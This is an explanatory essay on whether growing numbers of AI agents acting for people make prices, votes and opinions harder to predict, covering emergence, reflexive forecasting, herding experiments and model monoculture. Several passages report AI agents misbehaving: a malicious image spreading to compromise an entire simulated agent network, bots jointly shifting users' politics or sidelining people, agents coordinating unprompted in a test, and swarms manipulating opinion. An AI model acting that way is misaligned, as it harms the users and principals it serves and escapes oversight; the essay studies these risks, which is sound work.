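# Do more AI agents acting for people make collective outcomes less predictable?

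## AI agents acting for people, and the argument about their number

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. People and firms have begun to let such agents shop, trade, book, bargain and post for them, and one person's agent increasingly has to deal with another's. Some researchers argue that collective outcomes become harder to predict as these agents multiply, and some central banks argue the same about trading. Collective outcomes are those that many agents produce together, such as a price, a vote total or a prevailing opinion.

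Most agents in use in 2026 consist of a large language model (a system that produces text in reply to text) inside an ordinary computer program. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes the core of that program as a loop. The program sends the model the task, a record of what has happened so far and a request for the next action. It carries out whatever action the reply describes, adds the result to the record, and repeats. The record soon grows unwieldy, so the program works from a summary. An action can be a web search, a message to a seller or a payment, and the loop does not require a person to look at it first.

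An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Lawyers and economists have long used the term this way, and so does *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report. A principal gives an agent authority and instructions. To explain authority, *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) draws on Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which separates the actor, who speaks or signs, from the author, who owns what the actor does. On this account, an agent that books a hotel within the limits its principal set binds the principal as a signature would.

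*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares instructions to agents with contracts, which never cover every case. Someone who asks for a good laptop under $800 has not said whether a better screen is worth a week's delay, so the agent has to decide. The paper also describes a model by Liang (2025) in which "AI clones" look for matches on people's behalf among an unlimited supply of other clones. In this model, when a good match depends on enough traits, even small errors in how the clones represent people mean that a person would do better to meet just two others face to face.

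Agents acting for different people sometimes deal with each other directly. For a week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a marketplace called Project Deal, in which its Claude models bought and sold items for 69 employees, haggling on the messaging service Slack without human intervention. Baronchelli treats it as a small preview of what is coming. More often, agents affect one another through something they share. A thousand agents trading the same stock may never exchange a message, but each one's orders move the price that the others react to. Booking agents affect one another in the same way when they compete for the last hotel rooms in a town, as do agents that post in the same discussion thread. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to enrich the discussion ended up talking to one another and sidelining the people.

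### How far delegation has gone

The best figures come from shopping, where people often use AI for advice but do not delegate much to it. *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that 72 per cent of the 2,065 US consumers Visa surveyed had used an AI assistant, but only 23 per cent trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. The figure rose to 61 per cent when respondents were asked about agents whose transactions Visa managed, though Visa had some interest in publishing that result. In November, a Bank of America survey found that 72 per cent of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping, according to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026).

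The figures for web traffic are similar. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, also from November, in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic. That small share is growing fast. The research firm Emarketer counted 393 per cent more AI-referred traffic to US retail sites in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In the same month OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits a customer sets. But the agents may not be ready for this. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and only 57 per cent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games.

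AI agents can have a collective effect even when they only give advice and people do the buying. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that 45 per cent of people who use AI for shopping have made a purchase from a retailer that was new to them, so advice already moves demand from one seller to another. But more than half of shoppers who now ask an AI what they used to look up on Amazon still go back to Amazon to buy, according to the same article. Sellers also decide which agents to allow. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, and other retailers set different limits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

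There is less evidence outside shopping. Hammond and colleagues, writing in early 2025, called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare", though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars. The trend is plain enough, but routine dealings between different people's agents are still mostly in the future, so arguments about them are largely forecasts.

### The argument in five premises

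Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Agents that act for different people and organisations are multiplying.
2. These agents respond and adapt to one another.
3. Because they do, nobody can read the joint result off tests of single agents.
4. This difficulty grows with the number of agents.
5. Existing institutions, such as market rules, courts and platform policies, do not offset it.

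The conclusion is that collective outcomes become less predictable as more agents act for people.

The claims about adaptation and about single agents are the best supported, and neither depends on a large number of agents. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment with two driving agents that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They had trained one to yield to the right, as in the US, and the other to yield to the left, as in India. Each convention works well among drivers who share it, so a tester who examined either agent alone would have found it competent. Together, the two agents failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for a pair of models without the special training.

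This is usually called emergence. Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts shows it but none of the parts shows it when viewed individually. A traffic jam is an example. Studying one car on an empty road would never reveal the jam, but someone who knew where all the cars were and how each driver reacts to the car in front could compute it in advance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, uses a stronger working definition, under which nobody can deduce or explain the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the single components. If "single" means taken one at a time, the two definitions are nearly the same. If it means that even full knowledge of the parts and their interactions would not help, the definition is too strong for software, because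 one can run the agents together and observe what they do.

The idea's motto comes from the title of a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that the laws of elementary particles govern everything larger, but denied that one can start from those laws and work out how larger things behave. Large collections of particles have properties that require their own concepts, such as the loss of all electrical resistance in a superconductor. Baronchelli applies the motto to AI agents in an announcement by City St George's, University of London. According to the announcement, safety tests almost always describe a single agent, and the few tests of groups use one fixed group size.

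Anderson's essay supports well the premise that the behavior of a whole cannot be deduced from its parts. It gives much less support to the premise that larger numbers make outcomes less predictable, because a whole can behave differently from its parts and still be regular. A superconductor, for example, is far more regular than any one electron in it.

### Who makes the argument, and how

Hammond and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They discuss risk in general, with prediction as one part of it, and three of the seven risk factors they list are relevant here.

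They use "network effects" to cover the ways in which a change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, spreads through a group. In one of their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered ten factual questions from the text. It got about 96 per cent right at the start and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, though no single rewrite did much harm. They also cite work by Gu and colleagues (2024) on simulated networks of up to a million agents, in which one malicious image spread through routine exchanges and compromised the entire network. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so going from a thousand agents to a million would only double the time. Such fast spread is alarming for anyone who has to intervene, but it can be forecast rather exactly, even in a very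 large population. The articles also lost their facts at a fairly steady rate.

"Destabilising dynamics" covers what happens when agents keep adjusting to each other: feedback loops, endless cycles, sudden shifts, and chaos, in which a system follows fixed rules but tiny initial differences grow until long-range forecasts fail. Hammond and colleagues come closest to asserting the premise about number outright here, writing that chaotic behaviour "can become the norm as the number of agents increases". Their evidence is mathematical work on simple learning rules in abstract games, and they add that, to their knowledge, nobody has seen such dynamics in frontier AI systems.

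Hammond and colleagues use "emergent agency" to mean goals or abilities that a group has but none of its members has. Their hypothetical example is a set of moderation bots on a social network that together shift users' politics, although the designers of each bot only wanted it to raise engagement or filter out unwelcome posts. They call the whole topic speculative and note that it is the only one of their risk factors without a case study.

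Bariach and Law (2026) give a more literary version of the argument in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, published in the magazine *Noema* in November 2026. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer captains will heed the next warning. They argue that agents will face the same pressure, with no equivalent of a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. They call the result an unruly swarm, a population whose interactions produce "behaviors that cannot be predicted by aligning agents individually" (aligning an agent means making it act in accordance with human values).

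The story illustrates well that ninety well-behaved boats do not make a well-behaved fleet. It is weaker as an argument about prediction, because anyone who knows what a catch is worth and that nobody enforces the warning can guess how the next few mornings will go. The size of the fleet doesn't matter either, since the story would go the same way if nine boats turned back and one sailed on. Bariach and Law show that the good conduct of single agents is the wrong basis for a forecast, and that incentives are a better one.

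Baronchelli makes a different point, about consent. When thousands of agents bargain, they converge on going prices, standard terms and a common idea of what counts as a serious offer. Each bargain has an author in Hobbes's sense, a principal who authorised it, but no principal authorised the terms that prevail across all of them, and those terms limit what anybody's agent can get. This could be true even if everyone foresaw them, so it is not strictly a claim about predictability. But it explains why predictability is more than a technical matter, since principals would have no chance to object to an outcome that nobody chose or could foresee.

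Both essays rely on the premise that existing institutions do not offset the difficulty, and how far it holds depends on the setting. Agents that trade shares do so on exchanges that can halt trading, as happened during the crash of 6 May 2010. A shopping agent is already under some oversight, because it has a spending limit and the retailer can shut it out of its site. But a retailer's rules apply only on its own site. Baronchelli expects a handful of platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. If that is right, institutions will fail to offset the difficulty where prices, terms and habits form across platforms, because no operator can see enough of them or has the power to correct them.

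### Many principals, or one owner with many agents

Much of the public alarm in 2026 about "swarms" concerns large teams of agents run by a single owner, rather than agents acting for different people. The incident that year in which OpenAI's agents coordinated unprompted during a test involved, as Baronchelli puts it, "one population with one owner". *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger of the same kind, in which one operator uses many agents, possibly through thousands of accounts, to manipulate opinion.

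Whether agents have one owner or many principals affects how well anyone can predict what they will do together. A single owner knows every agent's instructions, can test the whole team before releasing it, can log the messages between agents, and can switch them all off. This gives the owner a basis for prediction, though it doesn't guarantee accuracy. When the agents have many principals, nobody holds the full set of instructions, and the principals have reasons to keep theirs private. Hammond and colleagues note that agents in such settings may never have trained together, and that even the companies that supply the models may be unable to get the information needed to measure the agents' joint behaviour. The principals' goals also differ, so one principal may want an outcome that another considers a failure.

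A popular form of the argument treats the two situations as one. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, that "the potential for mischief" rises with the number beyond that, and that large swarms should be illegal. This is a reasonable point about supervision, and Davenport's example, some 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on a mathematical problem, is a team with one owner. But the point does not apply to collective outcomes, which can be predicted without tracking each individual, as when statisticians forecast a country's retail sales.

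### The premise about number

The conclusion that more agents make collective outcomes less predictable depends on the premise that the difficulty grows with the number of agents. Without that premise, the rest of the argument still supports the claim that tests of single agents are not enough, but two agents would pose the problem as much as two million. The dispute is therefore over this premise, which is also the one that proponents of the argument most often leave unsupported.

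One reason to think that more agents make collective outcomes less predictable is that the number of possible interactions and combined choices grows much faster than the number of agents. N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, which is 45 pairs for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If each agent chooses between two options, there are 2^N possible combinations of choices, which is 1,024 for ten agents and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred. No testing programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of the combinations for a hundred agents. The mathematical results on chaos support the same conclusion for agents that learn from one another.

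But people almost always want to forecast the total, not which of the 10^30 patterns will occur, and a hundred agents voting on two options can produce only 101 totals. A larger population can make totals and averages easier to predict. Hadfield and Koh argue something similar about markets in which agents shop for people and sometimes buy the wrong thing. Prices will still reflect what people want, provided that each buyer is too small to move the price and that the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Adding buyers makes the first condition easier to meet, but it doesn't help with the second if the agents all lean towards the same marketplace.

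"More agents" can mean more participants in total or just more AI agents acting in place of people, and discussions of the argument tend to overlook the difference. If every shopper in a market uses an agent, the number of agents goes from none to millions while the number of buyers stays the same. Any loss of predictability would then come from how the agents behave, for instance from their speed or their similarity to one another, rather than from their number. Hammond and colleagues also give a reason to expect the total number of participants to grow. Software is easy to copy, so networks of agents may become much larger than the human networks they replace, as well as faster and more densely connected. These changes are separate, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

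The most direct test so far partly supports both sides of the dispute. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into groups of different sizes and rewarded them, pair by pair, for picking the same word. They conclude that interaction makes a group's behaviour harder to anticipate than a single model's, which closely matches the third premise. Yet with every model and every pair of words, larger groups became more predictable, until the winning word was effectively certain. The group size needed for this was two agents for some combinations of model and words and around ten thousand for others, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), the Copenhagen research group to which one of the authors belongs. Adding agents therefore made outcomes more predictable in the sense that repeated runs ended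 alike, but it did not help a tester who had studied single agents, or a group of fifty, to predict what five thousand would do.

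## What it means for an outcome to be predictable

Flint and colleagues could find a mixed result because "predictable" has several meanings. Four of them matter for populations of agents, and a population can be perfectly predictable in one sense and not at all predictable in another.

### Four senses and their measures

Spread across runs is how much the collective outcome varies when the same population starts again from the same conditions. If the outcome is a number, such as a closing price, the usual measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance from the mean over many runs. If the outcome is one of several options, such as the word a group settles on, entropy measures the spread. Options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on have an entropy of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A group that ends on the same word every time has an entropy of 0, a group that ends on either of two words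 equally often has 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits. Measuring spread takes experiments or simulations, because a real market or election happens only once.

Forecasting from the parts means predicting the collective outcome from tests of single agents. The error is the gap between that prediction and what the group does, and it can be large even when the spread is zero. In an invented example, ten agents each manage one person's savings, and all ten people keep the same amount at the same bank. A rumour about the bank appears. Agent 1 withdraws on the rumour alone, agent 2 withdraws once it sees one other withdrawal, agent 3 once it sees two, and so on up to agent 10, which waits for nine. A tester who shows the rumour to each agent separately sees one withdrawal in ten tests and forecasts that a tenth of the money will leave. But when the agents share the bank, agent 1's withdrawal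 triggers agent 2's, which triggers agent 3's, and so on until all the money is gone. This happens every time and in the same order, so the entropy is 0, but the forecast is wrong about nine of the ten agents.

Now suppose that agent 2 waits for two withdrawals instead of one. Testing each agent alone gives the same results as before, but in the full population only agent 1 withdraws, again on every repetition. Since the first population had ten withdrawals and this one has one, no calculation from those tests could predict both outcomes correctly.

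The problem lies partly in the tests. A tester could work out the outcome exactly with only a hundred questions, by asking each agent what it would do after zero withdrawals, after one, and so on up to nine. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) examines which aspects of a single agent's response one has to measure to predict how posts spread as agents share them. It also describes earlier work in which researchers predicted the behaviour of populations of language models from that of individual agents, in settings where any agent can meet any other and each responds to the population as a whole.

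Tests of single agents are a weaker guide to how a group will behave. In one contested scenario in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a predictor built on a single agent overestimated the population's average response by 0.18 on the study's scale, and the researchers calibrated their forecasts with data from interacting agents instead. Ordinary benchmarks are even less suited to predicting group behaviour. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) covers three commercial models in games about shared resources and concludes that a model that scores well on standard benchmarks may still produce strategies that undermine cooperation in a large group.

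Even a model that predicts a single agent's decisions well can go wrong over a sequence of them. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes predicting decisions that agents have already made from generating a whole sequence, where one mistake changes the situations that come later. A predictor that is right 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of getting twenty independent decisions in a row right. A forecast of the total can still be accurate if the mistakes cancel out, but less so if they push later ones in the same direction.

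The forecast horizon is how long a forecast stays useful, which depends on how fast small differences grow. To measure that growth, one can start two copies of a system from almost the same state and plot the logarithm of the distance between them against time. While the distance is still small compared with the range of possible states, the slope estimates the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. If λ is positive, an initial error d₀ grows roughly as d₀e^(λt), and it reaches the largest tolerable error D after a time of about (1/λ) ln(D/d₀). If errors double every hour, a forecaster who knows the present state to within 0.1 per cent and can tolerate an error of 10 per cent has a horizon of 6.6 hours. Measuring the present state ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 hours. A system with a short horizon can still have zero spread, because if its rules involve no chance, it repeats itself exactly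 when it starts from exactly the same state.

λ is hard to measure in language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares nearly identical runs of a model that writes out its reasoning. The distance between the model's internal states shrank as long as both runs produced the same text, then jumped once they differed by a single token (a word or piece of a word). Because tokens come in whole units, the researchers could not estimate λ reliably for the process overall. An agent's decision whether to buy is also all-or-nothing, so two populations of agents might look the same for a long time before one changed decision makes them diverge.

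Tail events are rare, extreme outcomes, such as market crashes. Few people expect to forecast the date of one, so its predictability depends on how narrowly the evidence constrains its probability. Repeated simulations narrow the range of plausible probabilities slowly. If a simulated market has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on any given day, a tester who simulates 1,000 days has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crash. A tester who sees none can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the daily probability is below about 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true figure.

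That calculation assumes that a crash has a fixed probability to estimate. Frydman, Goldberg and Mangee (2015), in *Knightian Uncertainty and Stock-Price Movements*, reject this assumption for the stock market, finding that its outcomes involve Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can reduce to a probability distribution. Their finding concerns stock prices in general, but it would matter most for crashes, because an estimate of a very rare event rests on the fewest observations and depends most on the assumed distribution.

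### Predictable to whom, and compared with what

How well someone can forecast an outcome also depends on what they can see. In the example of the ten savers, the principal of agent 5 knows at most that this agent will leave after four others, which doesn't help in guessing whether four others will. The bank, which is the platform here, sees each withdrawal as it happens and could forecast the rest after the first three or four. A regulator might be able to demand the settings of all ten agents and compute the outcome in advance, though perhaps not before the rumour spreads. An outsider sees a sudden run with no apparent cause. The population is the same in all four cases, so a claim that its behaviour is unpredictable is incomplete unless we specify who is forecasting it.

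The claim that AI agents make outcomes less predictable also needs a baseline, and the natural one is the same activity done by people. Markets crash and fashions change unpredictably when people act for themselves, too. A large spread in results among shopping agents would not show that agents reduce predictability if human shoppers, in the same shop with the same information, produced one just as large. Such baselines are scarce because hardly anyone has put the same group of people through the same events several times.

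### The music experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) investigated why hit songs do so much better than the rest, yet experts cannot pick them in advance. On their website, visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors were assigned to an "independent" condition and saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were split equally among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the eight worlds were in effect eight histories of the same market.

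The researchers ran this experiment twice, with 14,341 participants in total, mostly from a website popular with teenagers. In the first experiment (7,149 people), the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second (7,192 people), visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore. In both experiments, each world had about 700 people and the independent condition had about 1,400.

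Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability by comparing each song's market share, its fraction of all downloads in a world, between worlds. A song's score is the average difference in its share over all 28 pairs of worlds. With just three worlds, a song with shares of 2, 2 and 6 per cent would have differences of 0, 4 and 4 points, so its score would be 2.7 points. The average score over all 48 songs is U, the unpredictability of the whole market. Chance would produce some differences even if nobody influenced anybody, since each world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads to spread over the 48 songs. To estimate how much, the researchers split the independent group at random into two halves of about 700, calculated U for the two halves, and repeated the split 1,000 times.

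Social influence raised U above the independent level in both experiments, and by more in the second, where the signal was stronger. It also made success more unequal in all eight worlds. A song's quality, which the researchers judged by its share in the independent condition, still affected its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Salganik and colleagues point out that this unpredictability is hard to see from inside one world. The more people see of each other's choices, the more they appear to agree on what is good, so a hit looks obvious in hindsight, even though people in another world have agreed on a different one.

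U stayed fairly level as more participants joined, and Salganik and colleagues concluded that adding even more would probably not have changed it much. A larger crowd did not make the worlds' outcomes more alike, although 700 people is a small market.

Salganik and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call this unpredictability inherent and say that no amount of skill or information could remove it. The worlds contained different people, alike on average, who arrived in different orders. Someone who knew each visitor's taste and order of arrival could presumably have predicted much more. The experiment does show that knowing the quality of the songs and the general taste of the audience is not enough to predict the outcome, and in practice a record company rarely knows more than that. The comparison between the two experiments is also less controlled than the comparisons within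 each, because the layout changed along with the strength of the signal. The share of women also rose from 36 to 74 per cent, though the researchers doubted that the change in participants mattered much.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats this experiment with 13 populations of language-model agents and compares them with the human results. It again uses 48 songs, eight worlds, and weaker and stronger influence. Besides U, it reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares in one world are from those that independent choices would produce. If the agents in every world rushed to the same song, the divergence would be large but U would be zero, because the herding would be predictable. Some language-model populations do repeat themselves exactly. In the 13 populations, the divergence persisted as recommendations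 accumulated, but it developed differently from model to model and from world to world, so a comparison between "AI agents" and people has to name the model.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The discussion so far has assumed that forecasts don't affect the people they describe. But traders read price forecasts and voters read polls, and their agents can read both. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who learn of a forecast may act in ways that make it false.

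He took his example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, when he sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train. Holmes can go on to Dover or get off early at Canterbury, and Moriarty catches him if both choose the same station. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out as well, which makes Dover the better choice, and the reasoning continues without end. Any prediction either man makes about the other fails once the other can work it out and act on it.

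Morgenstern later solved this problem with the mathematician John von Neumann, and according to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, the two characters played a part in the creation of game theory. The solution is to choose at random. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether Moriarty catches Holmes. If Holmes picks Dover with a probability of 60 per cent, Moriarty can go to Dover and catch him 60 per cent of the time. If Holmes picks each station with a probability of 50 per cent, Moriarty has an even chance wherever he goes. This is the game of matching pennies, and *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* describes its only equilibrium as one in which each player correctly expects the other's probabilities but cannot predict the other's action. The entropy of Holmes's choice is then 1 bit, the maximum for two options. Rivalry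 can therefore make outcomes unpredictable even when there are only two parties.

Most public forecasts are not aimed at an enemy, and these have a better chance of being correct even after they are announced. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so that announcing a forecast of P leads to an actual price of 120 − 0.5P. A forecast of 100 would then lead to a price of 70, but a forecast of 80 would be correct.

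Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. The actual price is p = R(P), where P is the announced forecast and R describes how people respond to it. If R is continuous (a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump) and bounded (the price has to stay within some range), then R(P*) = P* for at least one value P*. With a single price, the actual price can only be equal to or higher than the lowest possible forecast, and equal to or lower than the highest, so the unbroken curve of R has to meet the line p = P somewhere in that range. For several variables, the proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election polls in the same year.

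A forecaster who knows how the price responds to forecasts can calculate P* without trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as saying that the forecaster reaches P* by adjusting each forecast for the reaction to the last, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). In the wheat example, such adjustments do converge on 80. If the price responds more strongly, as 200 − 1.5P, they move further and further from 80. A forecast of 90 produces a price of 65, and a forecast of 65 produces one of 102.5. Yet 80 is still a correct forecast here, and a forecaster who knew the formula could announce it at once.

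The forecaster may never find P*, even though it certainly exists, because the formula is hard to know. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know every equation behind R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that every degree of belief has its own P*. If half the wheat farmers ignore the announcement and go on expecting 100, the correct forecast in the first version of the example moves from 80 to 76.

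Palacio-Vera also shows that whether a correct public forecast is possible depends largely on whether people want to do what others do. If they all do, as in a bank run, and everyone believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even though nobody could have made a correct private one, because the announcement determines what people do. When a significant share of people want to do the opposite of the rest, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it.

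Continuity can also fail, as in an example from Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). A forecaster publishes a probability p that some event will happen. If p is 0.5 or less, the true probability becomes p + 0.01, and if p is above 0.5, it becomes p − 0.01. Any single forecast is therefore wrong by 0.01. The remedy is again to randomise. A forecaster who announces either 0.5 or a number very slightly above it, with equal probability, is right on average. Perdomo proves that such randomised forecasts always exist for outcomes within a bounded range, however erratically people respond, and that a forecaster can learn them efficiently from experience without knowing R.

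The forecasts can be correct and still be worthless. In this example, they give about even odds to an event that is then a coin toss, so their average squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0 would make the event almost impossible, and announcing 1 would make it almost certain. Either would cut the error to 0.01. The most accurate forecaster here is therefore one who steers the outcome, and a regulator would not want that to be why a platform's forecasts are good.

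The continuity condition connects this old debate with the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy a share if its forecast price is below some cut-off. If the cut-offs differ, a small change in the forecast changes only a few decisions, so R is almost smooth, and adding more agents with varied cut-offs makes it smoother. But if all 1,000 have the same cut-off, R jumps there. A forecast just below the cut-off makes them all buy, which pushes the price up, while a forecast at or above it makes none of them buy, so there may be no correct price to announce.

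Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the problem to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that, even in well-behaved markets, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani's result shows that public forecasts don't always defeat themselves, but it doesn't guarantee that a correct one exists in a particular market, or that anyone could find it.

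### Patterns and particular events

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the sciences of complex phenomena, including economics, can explain the principle by which something works and predict the pattern it will produce, but not the particular events. An economist can predict that a cap on rents well below the market level will cause a shortage of flats, but not who will fail to find one. The music experiment fits this description. Anyone who has read it can predict that a ninth world with visible download counts would be more unequal than the independent condition, and that its winner would probably not be one of the worst songs, but nobody could name the winner with much confidence.

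More agents can make a particular event harder to predict without making the general pattern harder to predict. Which of these matters depends on who is using the prediction. A central bank may only need to know that agents with similar instructions will tend to sell together, while a pension fund needs to know whether they will do it this month.

Hayek attributed the limit on prediction mainly to missing data, since nobody can collect all the facts that a full model of an economy would need. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, argues that Hayek's own method implies a problem with theory as well, because models of complex phenomena are incomplete. AI agents ease the shortage of data, at least for their operators, who can log every message and repeat every test, but they do much less to improve the theory. A platform's operator might have a complete record of ten thousand agents haggling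 over prices and still not know which recorded facts made the price rise.

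## Averaging over many agents, and how shared models undo it

Insurers depend on being able to forecast the total number of fires across many policies, even though they can't tell whose house will burn. Suppose each house has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a given year. An insurer with 1,000 policies expects 10 fires, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3, so 7 or 13 would be no surprise. An insurer with a million policies expects 10,000 fires, with a standard deviation of about 100, or 1 per cent of the expected total.

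If AI agents choose independently, as houses in different towns catch fire independently, their choices average out. The premise that prediction gets harder as the number of agents grows is then wrong for totals and averages.

### The variance of an average

Suppose N agents each decide how much to spend, and each agent's spending has variance σ². If the agents are independent, the variance of their total spending is the sum of their variances, Nσ². The average is the total divided by N, which divides the variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N. With a hundred times as many agents, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth as large.

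Now suppose that every pair of agents has correlation r. Each agent then adds σ² to the variance of the total, as before, and each ordered pair adds rσ². There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² [r + (1 − r)/N].

The part with N in it shrinks as agents join, but the r stays. Setting this variance equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the effective number, the number of independent agents that would have the same spread:

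n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people interviewed on the same street tend to give similar answers. In this formula, n stays below 1/r however large N becomes. With r = 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, a hundred to 9.2, a thousand to 9.9, and a million to just under 10. Baronchelli makes the same point about markets, where millions of participants can behave like a handful if they all think alike.

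This weakens the objection but doesn't support the premise. With r fixed at 0.1, the variance of the average falls as agents join, then levels off at a tenth of a single agent's variance. An increase in r can raise the variance, even without new participants. If 1,000 independent shoppers hand their shopping to agents with a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average spending goes up about a hundredfold.

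Correlation matters even more to anyone who has to absorb the total. For 10,000 independent agents, the standard deviation of the total is 100 times that of one agent, but if the correlation between agents is r = 0.1, it is about 3,160 times. The obvious worry is investment agents selling at the same time, and correlated votes are another.

### Where the correlation comes from

Agents can be alike because they run on the same base model, or on different models trained on much the same text. They may also have the same default prompt (the standing instructions that come with a product) or read the same news feed, and changing the model wouldn't remove the similarity that comes from a shared feed.

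In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this effect in trading agents. They split the part of an agent's behaviour that doesn't respond to mispricing into a component shared by its model family, one shared by the whole population, and one of its own. If these make up 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the variance, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.6 and two from different families have 0.2. So even if no two agents came from the same family, averaging over the whole population could never reduce the variance more than averaging over five independent agents. In their simulated market, the main population-wide component arose because all the agents started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time.

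Training can also make copies of one model more alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference training, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. The correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose from 68 to 78 per cent, so its developers would have little reason to skip this training.

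Agents may also become alike because they benefit from matching others. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes this from the similarity they have by default. Tests that isolate agents from each other can detect only the default similarity.

### How alike current models are

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They then scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers averaged above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the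 same motto word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of these answers and collected new ones from 15 more recent models. They found that two answers to the same request have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Some convergence remains, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. The newer models compared time to a river in 80 per cent of their answers, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and the original study had no human answers to measure the models against. Asking for something more original cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 to about 35 per cent across twelve topics.

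Agents that always rush to the same song are easy to predict, so even a perfect hivemind would not in itself make outcomes less predictable. The variance formula depends on whether agents deviate together from their expected behavior, and studies of errors come closer to measuring that.

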